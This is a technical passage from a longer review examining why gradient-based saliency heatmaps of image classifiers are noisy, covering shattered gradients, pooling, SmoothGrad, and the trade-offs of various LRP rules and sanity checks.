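As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $t$ rises to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces, with slopes 2 and −2. Feeding the result into a second copy of the layer gives four pieces with slopes of ±4. Ten copies in a row give 1,024 pieces with slopes of ±1,024, using 20 ReLUs. A network with a single hidden layer would need 1,023 ReLUs for that many pieces. The output of the ten-layer network stays between 0 and 1, but its derivative switches between 1,024 and −1,024 each time $x$ moves by about 0.001.

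No trained classifier looks much like this function. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) cites a general result that adding layers can increase the number of linear regions exponentially, while widening layers increases it only polynomially. Samek and colleagues describe the exponential growth as a worst case. These counts don't measure how many region borders lie between two similar photographs, or how much the gradient jumps at each border. Even a thousand tiny jumps might not visibly change the heatmap.

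Changing the ReLU itself gives better evidence. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained plain convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. Each used either the ReLU or $\frac1\kappa\ln(1+e^{\kappa z})$, a curve with a rounded corner that approaches the ReLU as $\kappa$ grows. They scored each gradient map by its expected frequency, which is high when scores vary from pixel to pixel and low when they form broad patches. On Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet photographs, the ReLU network scored 0.390 and a network with $\kappa=0.9$ scored 0.202 (in the paper's units). The score rose with $\kappa$ on all the datasets they tried, with ten random starts for each. So the sharp corner causes some of the noise, at least in small convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, which has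 a different architecture, the smooth version scored slightly higher than the ReLU version (0.248 against 0.239), contrary to the theory.

The on/off switching also makes it harder to train with a heatmap loss. The slope of a ReLU is constant on either side of zero, so the gradient of the loss contains no term for units that switch. Each training step therefore lowers the background gradients for the current images' on/off patterns, with no correction for how the step will change those patterns.

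### Shattered gradients

To study gradients without the complications of real data, Balduzzi and colleagues built networks that take one number and return one number. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLUs with random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next, 0.016 away. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. A 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections, fell between the two.

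Their theory explains the decay by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over all paths from a unit to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is on. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two inputs, as if coin flips had decided. With $N$ units per layer, standard initialisation gives the weights a variance of $2/N$. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by $N\cdot\frac2N\cdot\frac12=1$, but multiplies the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs by $N\cdot\frac2N\cdot\frac14=\frac12$. A skip connection adds a route that passes through no ReLU, which adds 1 to each factor and makes them 2 and $\frac32$. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is therefore

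$$\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^L\ \text{ in a plain network},\qquad \Big(\tfrac34\Big)^L\ \text{ with skip connections.}$$

At ten layers these are 0.001 and 0.056, so skip connections alone slow the decay but leave it exponential. If the residual network also has batch normalisation, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/(s\sqrt L)$, where $s$ scales each block's output before the network adds it to the skip connection. For a residual network of 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 if $s=0.1$ and 0.1 if $s=1$.

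The coin-flip assumption in these formulas describes two unrelated inputs. Two nearly identical images activate nearly the same units, so their gradients are more alike than the formulas imply, and only the experiment with the grid of inputs applies to close neighbours. The analysis also covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but their formulas don't predict by how much. In the barbell video from Samek and colleagues, which used the established VGG-16 classifier, the gradient fluctuated much faster than the prediction. Some of the effect therefore appears to persist after training, though this evidence comes from a single clip.

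Shattering also differs from the grain that people see in a heatmap. Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across inputs, whereas grain is variation between the pixels of one map. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two. In images, where adjacent pixels usually have similar values, sharp changes in the classifier's function should appear as fine detail in its gradient map. Their proof treats networks as kernel methods, a simpler class of models, and they advise caution about what this approximation implies for depth.

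Depth may also amplify noise within a single backward pass. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) traced the gradient backward through Inception v4, a deep ImageNet classifier. In irrelevant regions, such as a uniform background, gradients were fairly small in the late layers but large at the input pixels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to repeated multiplication by the weights. The observation comes from inspecting example maps, so it is suggestive at best.

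### Pooling and strides

Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in stages, and the backward pass has to spread the signal out again. Max pooling sends each patch's entire signal to the position that had the largest activation, while average pooling divides it equally across the patch.

A strided convolution also covers positions unevenly. When a 3-by-3 filter moves two cells at a time (a stride of 2), some cells lie under one placement of the filter, some under two and some under four. The number of terms summed in the gradient therefore varies from cell to cell in a regular, checkerboard-like pattern.

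*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel et al., 2023) measured the share of the gradient's power in high spatial frequencies at successive layers of a ResNet50. This share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes from the architecture, not training. When average pooling replaced max pooling, the curve clearly diverged from the original. Results for VGG-16 were similar.

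Muzellec and colleagues then removed the high frequencies from the gradient and tested how well the remainder predicted the logit's response to changes in the image. The filtered gradient did almost as well as the full one, and better than an all-zero, shuffled or random gradient. Their method, FORGrad, applies such a filter with a cut-off chosen for each network and heatmap method to maximise faithfulness on training images. It consistently raised the faithfulness of gradient-based heatmaps, measured by adding and removing pixels in order of their heatmap values. Some gain on this measure is expected, however, because the cut-off is chosen to maximise it.

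### More pixels, smaller shares

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and a 224 by 224 image has 64 times as many. Suppose slightly brightening a dog's ear raises the logit by the same amount at both sizes. The ear covers 64 times as many pixels in the larger image, so the average derivative per pixel must be 64 times smaller.

The noise need not shrink as fast. Suppose each derivative also has a random part, independent from pixel to pixel, whose total over the ear has the same typical size at both resolutions. The sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the random part of each derivative shrinks only 8-fold. The signal in any single pixel is then 8 times weaker relative to the noise, even though the total for the ear is as reliable as before. This is a simple model, and errors in real networks may well be correlated between neighbouring pixels. Samek and colleagues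 describe a similar accumulation in the output. Across 50,176 pixels, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output, which is how adversarial examples fool a classifier.

In this model, a reader can recover the signal by averaging over a region, because positive and negative errors cancel. They don't cancel in a heatmap loss that adds up the absolute values of the background scores, as the loss of Bassi and colleagues does, so the loss counts these errors as background influence.

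### What multiplication by the image changes

Gradient\*Input removes none of these sources of noise. Consecutive video frames have almost the same pixel values, so if a derivative jumps from 3 to −3 between them, its product with the pixel value jumps too. A checkerboard pattern in the gradient remains after multiplication, though it is dimmer where the image is dark. Multiplying an uncertain derivative by a known pixel value also doesn't make it more certain.

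Gradient\*Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which adds the edges of the photograph to the map and can make a noisy map look more orderly. Kim and colleagues list it among the methods meant to help with saturation, where the output has levelled off. A large pixel value can boost a small derivative, but it can't change a derivative of zero.

The difference between Gradient\*Input and input gradients is even smaller during training. The optimiser adjusts the weights and treats the pixels as constants, so, as Bassi and colleagues point out, a loss that penalises the background of a Gradient\*Input map reduces it by shrinking the input gradients there. The pixel values only scale how much each gradient contributes to the loss.

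### Averaging the noise away

Daniel Smilkov and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, SmoothGrad, in 2017. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise $r_m$ to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\nabla y_c(x+r_m),\qquad r_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The usual justification for averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, given in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), is that the derivative may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so its average over a neighbourhood is more meaningful than its value at one point. With enough copies, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the logit averaged over noisy versions of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the noise level $\sigma$ therefore sets a trade-off. More noise makes the map steadier,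 but the map then describes a wider neighbourhood and less of what happens at the image itself.

The benefit of SmoothGrad varies between networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that it lowered the expected frequency of the maps by 27% for the small ReLU network (from 0.390 to 0.286) and by 6% for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (from 0.263 to 0.247).

With 50 copies of an image, one heatmap takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, which a modern graphics processor finishes quickly if there are only a few images to inspect. Training on heatmaps takes far more computation, because every image needs a new heatmap each time the weights change. The dataset in the COVID-19 experiment of Bassi and colleagues had 13,932 images. With 50 copies of each, one pass through that many images would take about 700,000 forward passes and at least as many backward passes, for a single logit. Updating the weights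 also requires differentiating through the average, which means storing or recomputing the activations of every copy. Using fewer copies saves time but brings back noise. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

Some newer methods avoid SmoothGrad's sampling. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) computes expected derivatives across the network, smoothing only at the nonlinearities that cause the shattering, and reports being more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces each unit's hard on/off gate with a softer one given by a formula. The factor $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ in LRP-ε has a related effect and requires one backward pass. A smoothed gradient that is fast enough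 to compute might make a usable heatmap loss, but its speed doesn't establish that training on it would be stable.

Blurring the finished heatmap takes less computation than any of these. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared a Gaussian blur of Gradient\*Input maps with SmoothGrad, using a test that arranges several images in a grid and checks whether the heatmap points to the right one. The blurred maps located the image better and took far less computation. Blurring didn't help on a ResNet18, which the paper attributes to that network's batch normalisation. In another test, blurring lowered the localisation scores somewhat because it spread attribution into neighbouring cells of the grid. In a heatmap loss, the same spreading would carry attribution from the lungs across the edge of the mask, where the loss would penalise it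 as background.

### Whether the noise is in the map or in the network

Describing gradient heatmaps as noisy and proposing remedies assumes that something is wrong with the maps. One can object that the gradient correctly describes how the logit responds to very small changes in the input, so an erratic map means that the network is erratic. Kim and colleagues call this the hypothesis of truthful saliency maps and try to refute it.

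One study replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the trained network's saliency maps had nonzero values on the patch. In a second experiment, on 100 images, blanking out intermediate-layer activations at background positions reduced the correct class's lead less than blanking out those on the object. The study concludes that the network does not filter out irrelevant features, and that the map then highlights them.

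A nonzero derivative on the random patch means that the logit responds to those pixels, so neither experiment shows that the gradient was wrong. The patch was irrelevant to the task, but the network had not learned to ignore it, and a faithful heatmap should show that response. Kim and colleagues did show that a region can have a visible score even when it matters very little to the decision.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue the opposite, that the grain reflects the network's reliance on fine detail. Their strongest evidence is that smoothing the corner of the ReLU and retraining removed much of the grain, with no change to the heatmap method. The smoother networks were also less accurate when trained for longer without an accuracy cap, as one would expect if fine detail had been useful. Adversarial training offers similar evidence, since it also changes only the network, and Kim and colleagues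 themselves cite studies in which adversarially trained networks had much cleaner saliency maps.

A max-pooling layer responds only to the largest activation in each patch, so its uneven gradient accurately reflects what the layer computes. The high-frequency noise in the pooling results is therefore a property of the function, but it doesn't mark image features the network has learned to use, because an untrained network produces it too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether gradient noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

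Specifying the size of the input change resolves much of the disagreement. For an infinitesimal change, the gradient is exact and the noise is a property of the network. Testing whether a hospital marker decided the diagnosis involves a much larger change, such as deleting the marker. That change may cross many linear regions, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to its effect, even when computed accurately. SmoothGrad and low-pass filters describe the network's response over a somewhat larger neighbourhood, or to smoother changes, so they can be less faithful to the network at one scale and more useful at another.

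### Measurements by depth and by resolution

Few studies have varied depth or resolution while keeping everything else fixed, and their results don't show a simple rise in noise with either.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of different depths on Imagenette at 224 by 224 and found that the frequency spectrum of the gradient maps hardly changed. Their standard network for these images had five layers, so the result is weak evidence about a network with 121. It still counts somewhat against the claim that depth alone makes heatmaps grainy. The spectrum also measures only the grain within a map. Two deep networks could have equally grainy maps, but the pattern of the grain could change far more from one video frame to the next in one network than in the other. Balduzzi and colleagues studied this change between frames.

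The same group trained networks on Imagenette at four image sizes, from 46 by 46 to 224 by 224 pixels. The effect of the ReLU was similar at every size. A peak at medium frequencies, which they think reflects the network's use of object edges, was less pronounced for smaller images. They don't report that larger images had noisier maps overall.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) found nearly the opposite of the expected trend in networks that learn to play video games from the screen. For one architecture, Impoola, the sparsity of the saliency maps rose from about 0.72 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112 by 112. The gradient concentrated more on the player's character, nearby enemies and projectiles, and less on the background. The paper attributes this to small objects, which blur at low resolution and become distinct at higher resolution. A sparse map can still be noisy if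 it has a few erratic spikes, and these screens are much smaller than a medical image. But the result shows that extra pixels can add information, which the model with independent errors leaves out.

Bassi and colleagues' claim that gradients are noisy for large networks on high-resolution images is plausible for the reasons above, and it matches what many people have seen in gradient heatmaps. But the claim isn't based on measurements of how noise changes with depth or image size.

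### Why training on gradients failed in networks with skip connections

Bassi and colleagues found that VGG-19 was better suited to training on gradients than DenseNet121 and ResNet50. With VGG-19, training on Gradient\*Input did about as well as training on LRP, while with DenseNet121 it did far worse. Shattering alone doesn't explain this, because DenseNet121 and ResNet50 have skip connections, which should reduce shattering, and VGG-19 has none.

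Skip connections may protect gradients less than the theorem suggests. The predicted correlation of 0.7 between gradients at two inputs, at 100 layers, requires scaling each block's output by 0.1, which a standard ResNet50 doesn't do. Without the scaling, the predicted correlation is 0.1, so the gradients are mostly unrelated. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to DenseNet121, which concatenates feature maps instead of adding them.

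VGG-19 is probably also less shattered than the formula $(1/2)^L$ suggests, because the formula assumes that units behave like coin flips. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in plain networks this holds only with batch normalisation, which the original VGG-19 lacks. Without it, any two inputs activated more of the same units in deeper layers. By layer 50, each unit was either always on or always off, and units that never switch cause no jumps in the gradient.

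Batch normalisation may be the more important difference. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adding skip connections to their networks changed the high-frequency part of the gradient slightly, while adding batch normalisation generally increased it a great deal. They note that this is hard to reconcile with the finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise, and leave the matter open. DenseNet121 and ResNet50 both use batch normalisation throughout, so their skip connections may not make up for it. Pooling can't explain the failures, because it should add more noise in VGG-19, which has five max-pooling layers, than in DenseNet121, which has one, followed by average pooling.

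The comparison is also confounded because Bassi and colleagues used VGG-19 for 501 photographs of dogs and DenseNet121 for chest X-rays and faces, so the backbone, image type and amount of data all changed together. Training one backbone with and without batch normalisation, at several depths and on the same images, would separate these explanations.

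## How LRP's rules reduce noise and what they may lose

LRP-0 produces the same heatmap as Gradient\*Input, including the noise, so any advantage of LRP must come from its other rules. LRP-ε weakens the signal that passes through barely active units, and several other rules shrink or ignore negative contributions. Both approaches make heatmaps look cleaner but can remove real evidence, and some of the rules that produce the cleanest heatmaps give nearly the same one for every class.

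### How ε damps weak units

When a ReLU switches on, its factor in ordinary backpropagation jumps from 0 to 1, while the LRP-ε factor $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ rises steeply but continuously from 0. Two images just on either side of the border between two linear regions therefore get almost the same heatmap, although max pooling still causes jumps. Because the LRP-ε factor varies with the activation $a$, a heatmap loss can also respond to how active a unit is, which a hard on/off gate doesn't allow.

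The damping compounds with depth, since the signal along a path from the logit to a pixel is multiplied by the factor of every ReLU on that path. The table shows how much of the signal remains after 20 ReLUs with the same activation.

| Activation of each unit | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 15% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 15% |

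Noise falls because some paths lose a larger share of their signal than others. If all paths lost the same share, the heatmap would fade but keep its pattern. At ε = 0.01, a path through strongly active units keeps 5.5 times as much of its signal as a path through units with an activation of 0.1.

ε also weakens the signal more along long paths than short ones. The shortest path through DenseNet121 passes 5 ReLUs and the longest passes 121. With activations of 0.1 throughout, the short path keeps 62% of its signal and the long one keeps about 0.001%. In the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, gradients shatter more with every ReLU layer, so LRP-ε may be discarding the most erratic part of the signal. These percentages are calculated rather than measured, though, and real activations vary widely along a path.

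### The Taylor account

Bassi and colleagues also justify LRP-ε by deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017. A first-order Taylor expansion describes a function $f$ by its value and slopes at a reference point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_j(x_j-\tilde x_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big|_{\tilde x}+\rho$$

If $f$ is the logit and $f(\tilde x)=0$, the terms of the sum divide the logit among the pixels, with an error $\rho$. The reference $\tilde x$ should be close to the image and look realistic. Finding such a point for a whole deep network is intractable, so the framework expands each unit separately.

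For unit $k$, it assumes that relevance is proportional to activation, $R_k\approx c_k\max(0,\sum_j a_jw_{jk})$, with a constant $c_k=R_k/a_k$. LRP-0 follows from taking zero as the reference point for all the unit's inputs. LRP-ε follows from the reference $\tilde a_j=\frac{\varepsilon}{a_k+\varepsilon}a_j$, since the first-order terms are then

$$(a_j-\tilde a_j)\,w_{jk}\,c_k=\frac{a_k}{a_k+\varepsilon}\,a_j\,w_{jk}\,\frac{R_k}{a_k}=\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{a_k+\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

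The relevance at the reference point itself is $\frac{\varepsilon}{a_k+\varepsilon}R_k$, which is exactly the amount that ε absorbs.

According to Bassi and colleagues, the LRP-ε reference is much closer to the activations than zero is, which reduces the error $\rho$ and makes the heatmap more faithful. By the formula above, the reference's distance from an activation is $a_k/(a_k+\varepsilon)$ times zero's distance. With ε = 0.01, the reference is still 99% as far away as zero for an activation of 1, but only 9% as far for an activation of 0.001. It is therefore much closer only for units whose activation is not far above ε.

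A second weakness of the argument is that if $c_k$ is constant and the bias is zero, relevance grows linearly from zero to the actual activations, so both expansions are exact. Any benefit must come from departures from that assumption, which the derivation ignores. The Taylor account therefore adds little to the damping account. Both predict that LRP-ε differs from Gradient\*Input almost only at weakly active units.

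### Choosing ε

Only the ratio of ε to the activation matters, so a value like 0.01 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the activations. Suppose someone adjusts a ReLU network's weights and biases to make all the activations 10 times larger, then divides the last layer's weights by 10 to compensate. Every logit and input gradient stays the same. But with ε = 0.01, a path through 20 units that had activations of 0.1 now keeps 82% of its signal instead of 15%. Rescaling that has no effect on the network's decisions can therefore change its LRP-ε heatmaps, but not its Gradient\*Input heatmaps.

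Bassi and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 empirically. Batch normalisation keeps activations in a similar range across DenseNet121, so one value may suit all its layers. VGG-19 has no batch normalisation to do this. Setting ε in each layer to a fraction of that layer's typical activation would remove the dependence on activation scale.

Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, a paper on compressing networks, note that ε suppresses gradient noise only if it is large enough.

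If ε is too large, it erases weak evidence. At ε = 1, a path through 20 units with activations of 1 keeps a millionth of its signal, and a path through units at 0.1 keeps less than a trillionth of that. The heatmap then shows only the strongest chains of activation. A faint lesion or a small hospital marker can disappear, even if large weights in later layers make it decisive. A unit with an activation of 0.0001 and an outgoing weight of 10,000 adds 1 to the logit, but at ε = 0.01 it passes on less than 1% of that towards the pixels. Training a classifier on LRP-ε heatmaps could in principle hide a marker this way, though the classifier's weights would have to become extremely uneven.

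### Rules that favour positive contributions

The other common rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Writing $c_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$ for a contribution, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ for its positive and negative parts, the αβ rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{c_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}c_{j'k}^+}-\beta\,\frac{c_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'}c_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The most common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions disappear entirely, and the result is the z+ rule. LRP-γ gives positive contributions extra weight within a single fraction:

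$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{c_{jk}+\gamma c_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}\left(c_{j'k}+\gamma c_{j'k}^+\right)}\,R_k$$

At γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches z+.

The second hidden unit in the earlier two-input example shows how much these choices matter. It had a relevance of 0.005, and its inputs contributed 10 and −9.999.

| Rule | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 50 | −49.995 |
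| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 4.545 | −4.545 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.025 | −0.020 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.010 | −0.005 |
| z+ | 0.005 | 0 |

The αβ and z+ rules never divide by a sum in which large terms cancel, so no input can receive more than α times the unit's relevance. They remove the huge opposing scores much more thoroughly than ε does. But z+ gives $x_2$ a score of zero, even though setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the logit by 49.995. If a background marker influences a decision by lowering a class's logit, it can be completely absent from the z+ heatmap for that class.

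Many people use different rules in different layers. Becking and colleagues needed relevance scores for individual weights to decide which ones to remove when compressing a network. They used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule with β = 1 in the convolutions. They rejected β = 0 because parts of the network that had contributed only negatively might then receive no relevance. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues used z-B at the pixels of a VGG-16, LRP-γ in the convolutions, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01 in the later ones, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. People usually mix rules this way because they want a smooth map near the image, while layers close to the logit need less smoothing. Two published "LRP heatmaps" may therefore come from different calculations, and evidence about one may not apply to the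 other.

### Clean heatmaps that ignore the class

The most serious objection to the positive-only rules, from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) in *When Explanations Lie*, is that their heatmaps can fail to show where the relevance came from. Suppose a toy network has two units per layer, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the matching unit below and 30% to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the scores one layer down are 0.7 and 0.3. If it starts at the second, they are 0.3 and 0.7. Each further layer shrinks the gap between the two scores to 40% of its previous size, so after ten layers it is about 0.0001. Both starting points then give an almost even split, and so nearly the same heatmap.

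Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under the z+ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches, under mild conditions, a rank-1 matrix, which maps every starting vector to the same pattern and changes only its scale. The last layers can therefore hardly affect the map, even though they determine the predicted class.

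Negative shares can have the opposite effect. If each unit in the toy network passes 150% of its relevance to the matching unit and −50% to the other, the gap between the two units' relevance doubles at every layer and is 1,024 times as large after ten. This keeps the starting point visible, but it also magnifies small differences, including those that a reader sees as noise. A rule that suppresses this magnification may also lose the information about the class.

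Sixt and colleagues tested real networks, using 200 images with a small CIFAR-10 network, a VGG-16 and a ResNet50. Besides changing classes and weights, they started the backward pass from random relevance vectors at a chosen layer and measured how similar the results became as they moved down through the network. The z+ maps converged. For one photograph on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical, with a total difference of 0.000371 after scaling. Including negative contributions did not reliably prevent this. The αβ rule still converged with α = 2 and β = 1, and with α = 5 it converged considerably on ResNet50. Larger values avoided convergence but gave noisy maps.

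The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-ε, because its matrices contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues class LRP-0 as a gradient method and exempt it for the same reason, and adding ε changes the size of the factors but leaves the negative signs in place. The z-B rule used by Bassi and colleagues has no negative shares, but it applies to only one layer, and convergence needs a long chain of such layers. The theorem also doesn't show how much class information survives a very large ε.

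Convergence may also explain why training on LRP-γ or αβ heatmaps did not make classifiers resistant to background bias in preliminary experiments by Bassi and colleagues. If a heatmap hardly depends on the later layers, a loss on it would have little control over what those layers do with the background. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Bassi and colleagues published no scores for these experiments. They suggest instead that LRP-γ fails because it leaves out negative evidence, and αβ because deep Taylor decomposition doesn't justify it. Neither reason is convincing, because LRP-γ still gives negative scores unless γ is infinite, and z+, a special case of αβ, is one of the rules deep Taylor decomposition uses.

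A class-insensitive heatmap can still be useful for inspection. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision and do not score the inputs, and notes that they have helped people find spurious correlations. On that reading, a bright hospital marker in a z+ map is a reason to test the marker, but the map can't establish which diagnosis the marker supports.

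### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for heatmaps that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. This makes the network's outputs meaningless, so its heatmaps should change. Plain gradients pass this test. Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its maps stayed the same when the last layer was random. Sixt and colleagues found that the positive-only LRP rules also fail.

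Binder and colleagues, several of whom develop LRP, dispute what a pass is worth. The check compares maps before and after randomisation by their structural similarity (SSIM), which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated static have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is very low, which the check counts as a good result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the weights.

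They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the procedure. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so its score should stay near zero. In a VGG-16 with everything above layer 12 randomised, LRP still highlighted many of the same outlines and facial features and gave low scores to grass and the surface of a lake. Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer's weights in a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values, because the signal also travelled around that layer.

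These replies weaken the check as a way to rank methods. Another problem is that the original tests ignored the sign of the scores, and Integrated Gradients passes once the sign is included. But the objection to z+ still stands, because the replies don't explain why heatmaps for a cat and a dog should be almost identical. That comparison uses an intact network, and the random-vector test by Sixt and colleagues doesn't depend on random weights either.

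The check provides little evidence for or against LRP-ε. With a small ε, the map behaves much like Gradient\*Input and should change when the weights do, but noise alone could produce that change.

### What occlusion tests measure

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with an occlusion test, which covers parts of the image and records whether the class score falls as the heatmap predicts. They replaced patches 15 pixels wide with a blurred copy of the same area. Several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient, Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. They did not include Grad-CAM, and they reported the results as curves without a summary score.

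In the pixel-flipping test by Samek and colleagues, by contrast, Integrated Gradients did best at first. That test removes scattered pixels, which favors maps that find the individual points where the network is fragile, while blurring patches favors maps that are right on average over an area. A background marker usually covers many adjacent pixels, so the patch test is better suited to checking whether the network uses it.

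Guided Backpropagation scores well on the occlusion test even though its map can stay the same when the last layer is random. In a photograph with one main object, covering that object lowers the class score whether or not the map was specific to the class. Occlusion tests on such images can show that a map finds important regions, but not that it explains the chosen logit. A fairer test of class sensitivity would use images with two objects and check whether covering each one lowers the score for that object's class.

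### How quickly averaged maps settle

People often average heatmaps over many altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how many copies this takes. For any method whose scores stay within a fixed range, the likely error of an average over $m$ copies is at most proportional to the width of that range divided by $\sqrt m$. They bounded the range for the αβ rule with α = 1 + β, starting from a total relevance of 1. In a network of $n$ layers, the width is

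$$1\ \text{ if }\beta=0,\qquad 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}\ \text{ if }\beta>0$$

Neither expression contains the network's weights. The corresponding bounds for gradients and LRP-ε depend on the size of the weights in each layer, so this guarantee does not extend to LRP-ε. Only the bound for β = 0 is tight enough to be useful in practice. For β = 1 and 16 layers, the width is about 3.2 billion, even though the relevance adds up to 1.

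The experiments are more informative. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured the distance between two independent averages, each taken over 25, 50 or 100 altered copies. The table shows the median distance for squared gradients divided by the median for LRP, so a value above 1 means the LRP average was steadier.

| Network | β = 0, raw scores | β = 0, maps scaled to equal size | β = 1, raw scores | β = 1, maps scaled to equal size |
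|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 447–1,796 | 2.1–3.1 | 69–279 | 0.9–1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2,378–7,671 | 2.8–4.9 | 726–2,337 | 1.1–1.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 14,156–78,109 | 3.3–5.1 | 1,945–10,678 | 1.5–2.2 |

The raw ratios are very large mostly because gradients have larger numerical values. After scaling, LRP's advantage is about two- to fivefold for β = 0 and much smaller for β = 1. On ResNet50 with 25 copies, β = 1 had no advantage. Even a threefold advantage is useful, because gradients would need about nine times as many copies to match it.

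A steady map can still be unfaithful to the model, since a map that never changed would score perfectly on this test. Sixt and colleagues found that LRP with β = 0 ignores the later layers, and Binder and colleagues themselves cite the independence from weights to explain why LRP maps change little when weights are randomised. The experiments did not include LRP-ε, so they don't support the claim that LRP-ε is more stable than Gradient\*Input. That claim comes from Bassi and colleagues, who base it on the damping argument and their own training results.

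### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trace the noise of LRP-0 to its small denominators and propose a rule without any. For a fully connected layer with $N$ inputs, it is

$$R_j=\frac1N\sum_k a_jw_{jk}R_k$$

Relative LRP has no ε, γ or α to choose. Writing $R_k=a_kG_k$, as for LRP-Flex, shows that its map is cleaner because each ReLU multiplies the signal by $a_k$. Removing the division can't be the reason, because LRP-0 equals Gradient\*Input, which doesn't divide by anything and is just as noisy. LRP-ε multiplies the signal by $a_k/(a_k+\varepsilon)$ instead, which is close to $a_k/\varepsilon$ when ε is far larger than every activation. In a chain of fully connected ReLU layers, relative LRP therefore gives the same pattern as LRP-ε with an extremely large ε. This in effect fixes ε at the extreme where weakly active units lose the most.

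Nyiri and Gibaru say that relevance is conserved up to a factor. This factor depends on the activations, so the scores of two images aren't on a common scale. In residual networks, the rule also needs a normalisation wherever a skip connection rejoins the main path, because otherwise the two branches have different magnitudes and visible artefacts appear. This normalisation means that the method again divides by sums that may be small.

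The test of relative LRP kept only the highest-scoring pixels, blacked out the rest, and measured the network's accuracy. On a modified set of handwritten digits, keeping the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute scores gave an accuracy above 98% in every category. The other LRP rules also passed 95% quickly, so the differences were small. Keeping a digit's strokes on a black background also draws the digit, so the test partly rewards a map for tracing the object. The result is therefore weak evidence that relative LRP describes what a classifier uses, and even weaker evidence for a classifier that uses the background.

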